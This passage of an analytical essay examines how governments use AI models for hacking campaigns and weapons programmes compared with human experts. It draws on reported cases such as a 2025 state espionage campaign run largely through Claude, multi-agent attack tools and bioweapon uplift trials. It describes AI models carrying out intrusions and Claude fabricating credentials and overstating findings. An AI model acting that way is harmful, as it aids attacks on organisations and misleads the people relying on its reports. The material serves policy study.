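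Most misuse of AI is less ambitious. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that, of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data, 67.3% were used to write malicious software and only 6.5% to help move through a network after breaking in. These percentages don't measure harm, and one account used to run a whole intrusion may do more damage than a hundred used to write bad software. They also cover only users of Anthropic's models, which a careful state may well avoid.

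### The campaign of 2025

The first well-documented case of AI carrying out most of a state hacking campaign is the Chinese espionage operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a state-sponsored group that used Claude, the company's AI model, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of these organisations.

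People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed Claude's report and decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, worked out what each one opened and searched databases for anything valuable. A person made the final decision about what to take. Anthropic estimated from the speed and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

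Two examples in the report compare the time that Claude and its operators spent:

| Task | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching a database and extracting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

A person spent between 7 and 30 minutes on the two tasks together. At that rate, one operator could in principle handle 16 to 68 targets in an eight-hour day. The real number would be much lower, because these times exclude choosing targets, building the system that directed Claude and dealing with networks where the first attempt failed. Anthropic put the human share of the whole campaign at 10–20%, compared with about 5% in these two examples.

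Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The group therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Trying a false password is enough to expose it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes someone who knows the subject, so the state still needed some expertise of its own.

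A captive hacker might also hand over false results, but deliberately and where they were hardest to detect. Claude's errors seem to have been ordinary mistakes, which routine checks are more likely to catch. A government that can test what it receives may therefore find an unreliable AI model easier to manage than a resentful person.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free software that security professionals use to test networks, and its own programming mostly went into connecting that software to Claude. AI had taken over most of the work of breaking in, but the group still seems to have worked within a larger organisation, passing its access to other teams who could stay in the networks for longer.

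### State groups in 2026

A year later, Chinese groups were working on a larger scale. Sabin (2026), in the Axios article *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found that a China-linked group called Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days that October. The group used Artex, a tool that divides an attack among several AI agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a second, commercial model. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, tried Artex and found that it did what a human tester would do, at a scale and speed he thought no human could match.

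*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes one human operator directing the agents, which shared what they learned and changed course when blocked. One person could not have kept up with so many networks by hand.

Targeting an organisation is much easier than getting into it. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of the more than 200 targets. The true number may be higher, since a security company cannot see inside every network. Nine organisations in 11 days would still be a lot for one operator, particularly as the targets included foreign ministries and American defence, nuclear and semiconductor companies.

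Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, so it had skilled people long before it had Artex. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) says the group probably adopted the tool to gain more access in less time rather than to take on a new mission. Arghire's *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (2026) reports that Storm-0940, another Chinese state-sponsored group, used the same tool against hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of them.

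Google's report of September 2026 covers several governments, which use AI in quite different ways. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a China-linked group that was trying to automate both the break-in and what follows, asking several models to write exploits and fix errors. A Russia-based group experimented with AI to search Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. Iranian operators used AI for propaganda and false identities. Google said AI had made this influence work more productive but had not produced a major leap. ITPro reported that another China-linked group, which attacked American medical facilities, ran its own model on cloud computers it had broken into.

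Google reported in November that state hackers had moved further towards automation. It had seen free AI attack tools used against an American aerospace organisation and others in Asia, and a China-linked group was building its own automated system, probably for espionage. In early December, American officials told The New York Times that Chinese-linked hackers had probably used an AI tool against systems at the CIA and FBI, according to EconoTimes' *Report Says Chinese-Linked Hackers Likely Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2026). It was not yet clear how much the breaches mattered. If the hackers reached anything sensitive, that would be the best evidence so far that these tools help against well-defended targets.

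Some attacks still need very little AI. In early November, hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators at dozens of European grocery stores in one night and spoiled the food. A former FBI official thought a government was behind it and called Russia a reasonable first suspect, while others suggested Iran. Sabin found no clear evidence that AI had played a part. When systems are this poorly protected, hackers can already do a lot without AI, so it has less to add.

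Western security agencies mostly say that AI makes attacks faster. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) summarises guidance from the American agency CISA and alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany as describing familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. That description fits Vapor Panda well. It fits the search for new flaws less well, because a government that finds more zero-days can attack systems it could not have entered before, however many people it had.

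### Criminals, students and the state

Some of the most automated attacks of 2026 have no known connection to a government. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation that Google believes was the first in which AI handled every stage without human involvement. The system watched for new software fixes, inferred which flaws they repaired, then wrote and used exploits for those flaws. Google named no group or state. It attributed the attack to Russian speakers because the code contained Russian-language comments. The victims appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites.

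"Russian-speaking" describes only a hacker's language. Russian speakers live in many countries, and many Russian-speaking hackers are ordinary criminals. Anthropic, for example, describes one who stole a company's data and demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, and a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who sold fake access to Claude. A threat model that counted all of these as Russian state activity would make the state look much more advanced than the evidence shows.

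Anthropic now considers an attack's sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind it. Sophistication used to be a better clue, because an elaborate, patient operation suggested a government and a crude one suggested amateurs. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A lone French-speaking activist broke into political and media websites, in one case taking about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

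A group in the Chinese city of Changsha is harder to classify. At least two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group used AI to look for flaws around the clock, and one line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. It also collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, and Anthropic calls the operation espionage. But Anthropic names no government employer, and the members carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China, which seems odd for a foreign intelligence service. They may have been working for a contractor, hoping to impress one, or simply stealing.

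Whatever the explanation, two students and their colleagues ran a research programme that would once have needed a team of specialists. This supports the view that weaker actors gain most from AI. The Chinese state benefits too, because it already buys security flaws and hacking services from people much like this group and could now get more from each recruit.

Criminals and states may have similar tools, but a criminal can steal from whichever target is easiest to break into, while a government usually wants a particular ministry's correspondence or a particular company's designs. AI's high failure rate therefore matters less to the criminal, who can move on to another website when an attack fails. The government also needs analysts who can use what it steals.

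### What AI costs compared with an expert

The cost of finding a flaw depends on which attempts are counted. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic described using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50. But Anthropic had made about a thousand runs, at a total cost of just under $20,000, and could not have known beforehand which one would succeed. The other runs turned up several dozen more findings, so the computing cost was probably several hundred dollars per finding.

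In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 examine 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Each run cost $1.22 on average, and the whole search cost $3,476. It found two new flaws, so the cost per flaw was $1,738, more than a thousand times the cost per run. The calculation is the same as in the earlier comparison of coerced and hired experts, but here each attempt costs very little and is very unlikely to succeed. The difference between cost per run and cost per flaw matters when interpreting the $4 that Xint reported for one critical flaw in September 2026.

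Turning a flaw into a working exploit costs more. Anthropic's April report describes two cases where Mythos Preview built exploits for known Linux flaws, one for under $1,000 and the other for under $2,000, each in less than a day. These costs are far below the millions that brokers advertise, partly because the most expensive exploits are harder to build, since they have to work reliably against a fully updated phone.

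*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of what AI agents and human experts cost. The researchers had ten professionals and several AI agents test the security of a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. The best agent came second overall. One version of it cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. About 18% of the agent's reports were false alarms, and it struggled with tasks that required clicking through windows on a screen.

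AI's price advantage over human experts shrinks when some of its attempts fail. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. An expert paid $60 an hour would cost $1,200, so if the expert always succeeded, AI would be cheaper per success only if each attempt cost less than $360. The simulation had no active defenders, and on a real network each failed attempt might alert someone. But newer models probably succeed more often, and a government in a hurry might pay extra for an attack that takes hours instead of days.

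The only figure from a real state campaign that can be used to estimate cost comes from Vapor Panda. According to Trent, its agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, for planning alone in a single intrusion. At illustrative prices of 50 cents to $5 per million tokens, that would cost $700 to $7,000, a trivial sum for a government that wants to read a foreign ministry's email.

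Human review can cost more than the computing. To use invented numbers, if an expert on $60 an hour needs four hours to check each flaw that AI reports, and one report in five is real, the checking costs $1,200 for every real flaw. Automatic tests can reduce this a great deal, because a program that crashes or a lock that opens shows that the flaw is real. But they did not prevent hundreds of exploits from appearing in October 2026, within days of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. Most of the exploits did not work and were probably AI-generated, so somebody with skill had to pick out the few that worked.

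Published figures usually also leave out the wages of the people who set up the search and the cost of the copies of the target's software or equipment needed for testing. Attackers can shift some of the computing cost to their victims. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's stolen AI accounts, and ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's account after breaking in. According to Mitchell, the average black-market price of such accounts more than doubled during 2026, which suggests that demand is growing faster than supply.

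Attackers are exploiting more software flaws as flaws become easier to find. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count does not show how many of them AI found, and some of the rise may come from defenders getting better at detecting them. Still, a rise is what one would expect if exploits had become easier to develop.

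Cost may not be AI's main attraction for governments. Many of them pay their hackers far less than $60 an hour, so replacing the hackers would save little money. But training more hackers takes years, and governments cannot easily shorten that by spending more.

### North Korea

AI substitutes for experts if it reduces the number a government needs, and complements them if it makes each one more valuable. Which of these happens depends on how much work there is to do. If AI did 85% of the work in every operation and people did the rest, a government with 100 hackers could run the same operations with 15 of them, or keep all 100 and run almost seven times as many operations. A government with few targets would stop recruiting, while one with many would want more hackers than before and might be more willing to bribe or threaten them. China's groups seem to be in the second position, since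 they have used AI to attack more organisations and there is no sign that they have let anybody go.

North Korea is a useful test case because it is isolated, short of money and already relies on hackers it trains itself. It also sends out thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities and pass most of their pay to the regime. AI helps some of them keep jobs they lack the skills for, and in August 2025 Anthropic reported that AI was also helping them pass interviews and communicate in professional English. The regime used to train such workers for years first, and the number it could train limited the scheme.

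With AI, North Korea needs fewer good programmers, but it still needs a person in each job, and AI makes unskilled workers much more useful to it. It also needs accomplices abroad for physical tasks that an AI model can't do, such as taking delivery of laptops. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept their company laptops running in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States.

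The scheme also gets around the monitoring problem. The foreign employer judges the work and fires anyone who does it badly, so officials in Pyongyang only have to track earnings. Many of these workers are hardly free. A 2022 US government advisory said that the regime can keep up to 90% of its overseas workers' wages and watches the workers closely. Here AI has made coerced workers more productive rather than replacing them, which gives the regime a reason to send more.

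The largest theft on record shows how much North Korea still depends on deceiving people. In late October 2026 hackers took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account:

1. In June, an employee on the team that managed Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance later replaced the employee's computer and changed the passwords.
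2. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a job that did not exist, in a process that included a video meeting with the supposed company's chief executive. The engineer then downloaded malicious code.
3. On 20 October, the hackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems.
4. On 29 October, they began emptying the wallets. They moved 233 million units of one currency in four minutes.

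The hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance said it had frozen about $2.85 billion in assets.

The AI tool in the third step belonged to the victim. The earlier steps used tampered software and a sham interview, neither of which requires AI. If a company gives an AI tool access to its developers' machines, an intruder who takes over the tool can gain an insider's access without bribing or threatening anybody. The hackers probably used automation of their own afterwards to move the money and cover their tracks, according to an analysis by the company Chainalysis that Sabin cites.

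The theft took almost five months to prepare, while Vapor Panda went through more than 200 targets in 11 days. The target was one well-guarded company holding billions of dollars, so it was worth spending weeks on a single engineer, and the hackers needed somebody who could play a chief executive convincingly. AI may soon take over this work. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, spread through networks and impersonate recruiters. If AI can eventually conduct a whole interview convincingly, North Korea could approach thousands of engineers at once and would need far fewer people who speak good English and can keep up a lie.

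## Weapons development: what AI can and cannot supply

A weapons programme has to end with something physical, and AI mostly speeds up the part of the work that consists of thinking. How much time this saves depends on how large that part is. If thinking takes up a share s of a programme's time and AI makes it k times faster, then:

new length ÷ old length = (1 − s) + s ÷ k

Suppose a programme would take ten years and AI makes the thinking ten times faster. If thinking takes up 80% of that time, the programme shrinks to 2.8 years. If thinking takes up 30%, the programme still takes 7.3 years, and even instant thinking would only reduce that to seven. This calculation is rough, because good thinking can also reduce the physical work by avoiding experiments that would have failed.

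AI already does some scientific thinking very well. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, with only high-level human input, had trained a scientific model that outperformed one recently published in the journal Science and was 100 times smaller. But this work happened on computers, where AI can test ideas without waiting for a laboratory.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical programmes

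*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) draws on a year of surveys, interviews and workshops with weapons experts, sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It concluded that AI was making weapons work more efficient but had not removed the main obstacles. Some of its claims about AI's abilities have probably become outdated since September 2025, but its points about materials and factories should hold for longer.

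The hardest part of a nuclear programme is getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants, a lot of money and usually many years. Bajema and Zarka think AI could help with simulations, component design and running the plants, but would not make a programme much cheaper or less risky overall. Libya had centrifuge parts and warhead drawings, so better information would not have solved its main problem.

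Biological programmes can be much smaller, and much of their equipment has ordinary medical uses, so more of the difficulty lies in knowledge and skill. AI helps most at the start, when scientists are reading the literature and choosing what to try. It helps less with turning an organism into a weapon, because that work has almost no civilian use and there is little public data for AI to learn from. A state that kept the records of an old programme would have an advantage here.

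Governments have known most chemical weapon designs for decades. In 2022 the chemist Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that AI software for discovering medicines had suggested, in less than six hours, 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. The result alarmed people, although the researchers made none of the molecules. Few states are short of ideas for poisons, and Bajema and Zarka point out that the existing ones work well enough to leave little reason to invent more. A programme also needs ingredients, a plant and people who can work there safely. In the 1980s Iraq built chemical weapons without AI, getting much of its equipment and ingredients from foreign companies, and used the weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. Stricter export controls have since made such purchases harder.

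AI therefore seems likely to make the most difference to biological programmes, where skill matters more than materials. How much difference it makes depends on whether it can supply that skill.

### What written instructions leave out

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as information "that can be formulated in words or symbols". A spy can photograph such information, and an AI model can learn it. In a 1995 paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they argued that nuclear weapons also depend on tacit knowledge. They thought that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, the next generation would have to do much of the inventing again.

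Some leading physicists badly underestimated the engineering needed to design the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. They expected the design to be easy once the uranium and plutonium were available, and future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory for that reason. The first plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, though some of them were there because the laboratory had also taken on purifying plutonium.

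When the Soviet Union set out to copy the American atomic bomb, it had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, that copying the bomb still took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer and ended up with a different design, even though it had scientists who had worked on the original. Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviets, for example, also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war.

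A better test took place inside the United States. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, describes the early failures of Livermore, a second weapons laboratory that the government set up in 1952. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. The designers had chosen unfamiliar designs, which must explain part of the failure, but they failed despite having money and materials and no foreign government trying to stop them.

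MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, running on the fastest computers in the world, but they insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Dennis writes that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty such designers.

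MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves gave three reasons not to overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. A country starting now can learn from earlier programmes roughly how hard the job is. Its engineers can pick up some of the necessary skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional arms. And a crude bomb might need less skill than the sophisticated ones that American designers were used to building. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge delays a determined state but does not stop it. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design and enriched uranium from China in 1982. This did little to speed up its programme, but it still built a bomb.

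### Why the Soviet Union could not just pay for it

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose argument about AI and "de-skilling" came up earlier, reached similar conclusions about biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, she pieced together the history of the American and Soviet programmes from existing studies and interviews with scientists who had worked in them.

The anthrax plant in Kazakhstan is her best example. As described earlier, the weapon's designers had to come and help, and their visit filled the gaps in what the staff knew. But the staff then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to their plant, and the resulting weapon was different from the original. So the instructions were incomplete, and some of the knowledge the plant needed did not exist anywhere until its staff produced it. Neither a kidnapped designer nor an AI model that had read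 every document in the Soviet archives could have supplied it.

The Soviet bioweapons programme's huge budget paid for buildings, equipment and tens of thousands of employees, but money was less useful for getting those employees to learn from one another. Secrecy rules kept scientists in different institutes apart, so one group might spend months on a problem that another had already solved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that the right information and experts were not enough, because success also depended on intangible factors such as how managers organised the work. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former plant in Kazakhstan, likewise found that a useful weapon took more than money, recipes and equipment.

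AI could ease part of this problem. Scientists who are forbidden to meet could still use a model trained on all their written records, including those of unpublished failed experiments. But the model would not learn what people did without noticing and so never recorded, and a security service might object to putting all its secrets in one place.

The Soviet programme did eventually produce weapons in large quantities. A rich state with decades to spare can make up for a badly run programme, but most governments that might be tempted by AI lack that money and time.

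### What the trials found

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best direct evidence on whether AI can replace practice. Novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal and a list of materials, some of them unnecessary, but no teacher or written procedure. The AI models had their safety filters switched off. Only nine people completed the three core tasks, and AI made no detectable difference.

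This result is weaker evidence against AI's usefulness than it looks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.62.

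One result also counts against the importance of tacit knowledge. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Nearly all the other trials tested plans on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the early trials and concluded that AI did not yet pose an immediate risk. It also pointed out that planning is an early step and that nobody had studied how much it affects later steps. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic later ran trials with trained biologists, and *RSP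 Evaluations* summarises the results from April 2026. In all the trials below, the comparison group had the internet but no AI.

| Trial | Who took part | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | No significant improvement in plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | No significant improvement; the biologists gained more |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Plans scored about 2.5 times as high |
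| Anthropic, November 2025 | Biologists with doctorates | Virology protocols scored almost twice as high |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Average score of 0.64, against 0.37 without AI |

The later models clearly helped more, but no biologist in the 2026 virology trial produced a complete protocol, and those using the newest model still made 4.3 critical errors on average. The figures are also noisy. People using Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors (6.6) than people using the older Opus 4.5 (5.6), most likely because of chance and differences between the participants. The developer ran the later trials itself, although outside contractors did some of the grading.

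States employ trained scientists and give them laboratories, so they would most like to know how much AI helps such people. None of these studies measures that, and there seems to be no published trial comparing experienced biologists' laboratory work with and without AI. The only large laboratory trial used novices, and its models are now more than a year old. By April 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 0.57 on a test of practical virology questions on which human experts averaged 0.22.

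Without measurements, developers rely on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (June 2026) concluded that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic wrote that its smaller Sonnet 5 model gave limited help to people otherwise unable to develop such weapons. These assessments suggest that the company no longer worries only about novices, but they do not prove that skilled users gain more, because they cover different models.

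### Recognising a wrong answer

AI did so little for the novices partly because they could not tell when it was wrong. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than people without it, but were about as likely to order the right things. Their belief that AI was helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

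Novices can also fail to make full use of an AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another 2026 trial, novices with AI answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices without it, but less accurately than the AI alone. They must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers.

This matters more in a long project. Suppose one depends on 20 decisions, all of which have to be right. In one case, the staff accept all of the AI's answers. In the other, a team of experts catches and corrects four in five errors.

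| AI is right on each decision | Success if nobody catches errors | Success if experts catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 12% | 67% |
| 99% of the time | 82% | 96% |

The experts are more than five times as likely as the other group to succeed with the weaker model, but the two groups are almost equally likely to succeed with the better one. The numbers are invented, and real projects allow second attempts, but the example shows how experts could become less of an advantage as models improve. This is the main reason not to treat the 2025 trial as permanently reassuring.

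The calculation assumes that the experts know the right field. In a small 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, trained biologists who used AI to answer questions about an unfamiliar subject did slightly worse than those who didn't use it. The difference could be due to chance, but some of the AI users had believed things the AI made up. Experts may also misjudge a model that knows more than they do, and reject its best suggestions.

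Experts can check an AI's advice by experiment, but this is harder in weapons work than in hacking, so bad advice does more damage there even if the AI makes no more mistakes. The Chinese hackers in the 2025 campaign could find out that a password was false by trying it. A biologist may wait weeks to find out that an early step went wrong, and contamination can ruin a batch even when the advice was sound. A covert nuclear programme might not dare to carry out a test because it would be so visible.

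### Laboratories that need fewer hands

The obvious reply to the tacit-knowledge argument is that machines will do the manual work, as has happened before. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first a laboratory needed a technician with a rare skill, or "golden hands", to get it to work, but now it buys a machine and trains somebody to use it.

AI may speed up laboratory work. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient by proposing changes and learning from the results of experiments that people carried out. A robot that took over part of the procedure showed a similar improvement, but its output was only about a tenth of what people achieved by hand. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated more of the work. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 small experiments and an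 automated laboratory carried them out, which cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still prepared the ingredients and looked after the machines.

This is good evidence that AI can direct routine biology with few skilled lab workers. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because automated laboratories are best at repeating small, standard procedures thousands of times, while the Soviet plant's troubles came from making something unusual in large quantities. A company that runs such a laboratory for customers can also see what they order. A government could build its own, but it would then need engineers to keep it working, and export controls could restrict the equipment too.

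Bajema and Zarka expect the need for tacit knowledge to fall faster if AI combines with capable robots or begins to advance science by itself. AI has already begun to advance mathematics by itself. Robots are further behind, and nuclear programmes would benefit last, because robots do not greatly shorten the time a plant takes to enrich uranium.

### Which states gain most

The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that states with plenty of expertise and money would gain most. Such states can build models for their own purposes, train them on classified data and catch their errors. But a state with a full programme usually has the weapon already, or could have it soon. AI may improve its designs and speed up its work, which could be very dangerous, without changing whether it becomes a weapons state.

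A state with no experts has the most to learn from AI but is the least able to use it. Several of the experts thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers. This seems right for the first few years, but a government can wait longer than a lone attacker and could use AI to train students who would be competent a decade later.

AI probably improves the prospects most for states that have some experts but too few. Their scientists can recognise many wrong answers, and AI can fill in for the colleagues they lack. A good microbiologist who knows little about engineering can ask sensible questions about it and understand most of the reply. If such a state also has the materials, a modest improvement in its chances could decide whether it gets a weapon. It is hard to say how many states fit this description, partly because secrecy keeps a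 covert programme's few experts from working together.

Some of the people such a state used to hire would be easier to replace with AI than others. Vyacheslav Danilenko gave lectures in Iran, and an AI model might cover much of what a lecturer can put into words. But Dennis thinks Iran was trying to buy Danilenko's practical experience, which is harder to replace. AI also could not have supplied Karl-Heinz Schaab's rotors or the on-site help that the plant in Kazakhstan needed.

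If a programme needs ten specialities and has seven, AI that supplies two of the missing three still leaves it without a weapon. An expert in the tenth speciality, who is likely to be someone with practical experience, then becomes more valuable to the government. The government may become more willing to pay that person a great deal, or to use force. But force would work badly, because a state that lacks a speciality has nobody, except perhaps an AI model, who can check the captive's work.

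## Secrecy and control: AI tools compared with people

A person who works on a secret programme can leak secrets, defect, refuse an order or die. AI seems safer on all four counts, so a government might prefer it even where people do better work. But the government may not control the AI it depends on, and it still has to check the AI's work.

### Scientists as targets

Governments have been attacking one another's weapons scientists since the Second World War. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark report nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep a rival from getting weapons of mass destruction. (Frazier cited their count as more than 100 scientists, perhaps because some cases involved several people.) At least four countries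 did this: the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union. Their targets worked for nine national nuclear programmes.

Jordan and Whitlark report that Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, compared with ten in all earlier attacks since 2007. They doubt that killing scientists stops a nuclear programme. They expect a delay at most in Iran, which may have thousands more scientists, and they think such attacks could make a government want nuclear weapons more.

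The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* argues that the killings did serious damage. The institute identified 19 dead, including 11 whom the Israeli military had named. Of those 11, six were explosives experts and six had been senior managers at the organisation responsible for the weapons work. The institute thinks only a few people are likely to have known how all the parts were meant to fit together, because fear of leaks in the programme was so strong.

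The disagreement is mostly about how widely Iran had spread its knowledge, which outsiders can only guess. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points out that nuclear programmes depend on tacit knowledge. This knowledge can survive the bombing of a laboratory, but some of it is lost when the scientists die. Ten of the eleven scientists had held university posts, so their former students probably still have some of what they knew. The scientists' experience of running a secret weapons project is harder to replace.

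AI could have made Iran less dependent on these scientists only to the extent that they had written down what they knew. In 2003, when Iran was shrinking its weapons project and hiding what remained, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi urged his colleagues to document all their work. He died in the 2025 attack. A model trained on such records could still answer a young engineer's questions after the people who wrote them were dead. It also could not be intimidated. The institute reports that Israel used social media to threaten many more scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants.

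But records can also be stolen or destroyed. Israel stole Iran's nuclear archive from Tehran in 2018 and destroyed another copy in 2025. A model trained on secret records would have the same weakness. Extra copies would protect it against bombing but make theft more likely, and one stolen copy could reveal far more than any one defector knows. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 20% chance of being destroyed and a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. With four copies in different places, the chance that all are destroyed falls to 0.2%, but the chance that at least one is stolen rises to 19%.

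### Four sources of AI

How exposed a government is when it relies on AI depends on where it gets the model.

| Source | Who can watch the work or cut it off | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rented foreign model | The developer and its government | Refuses some requests, and the developer may keep its best models to itself |
| Open-weight model | Nobody outside, if the state has its own computers | Months behind the best closed models |
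| National model | Only the state and its staff | Very expensive, and needs scarce AI researchers |
| Stolen weights | Nobody, once the state has its copy | Hard to steal, and soon out of date |

A government that rents a model has to send its questions to someone else's computers. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe one of the resulting dangers as the "panopticon effect", a term from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in which whoever controls a network watches what passes through it. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 in much this way. For a weapons programme, this could be worse than a ban, because its questions would show which problems it had not solved, and the developer could pass them to its own government without telling the customer.

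The chokepoint effect is the ability of whoever controls a network to cut others off from it. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including governments allied to the United States. International customers regained access to Fable on 1 July. A government under sanctions would be unlikely to get better treatment than those allies did.

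An open-weight model avoids both dangers, because the state runs it privately and nobody can take it back. It is less capable than the best closed models, though by how much depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the date a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months, with closed models able to handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

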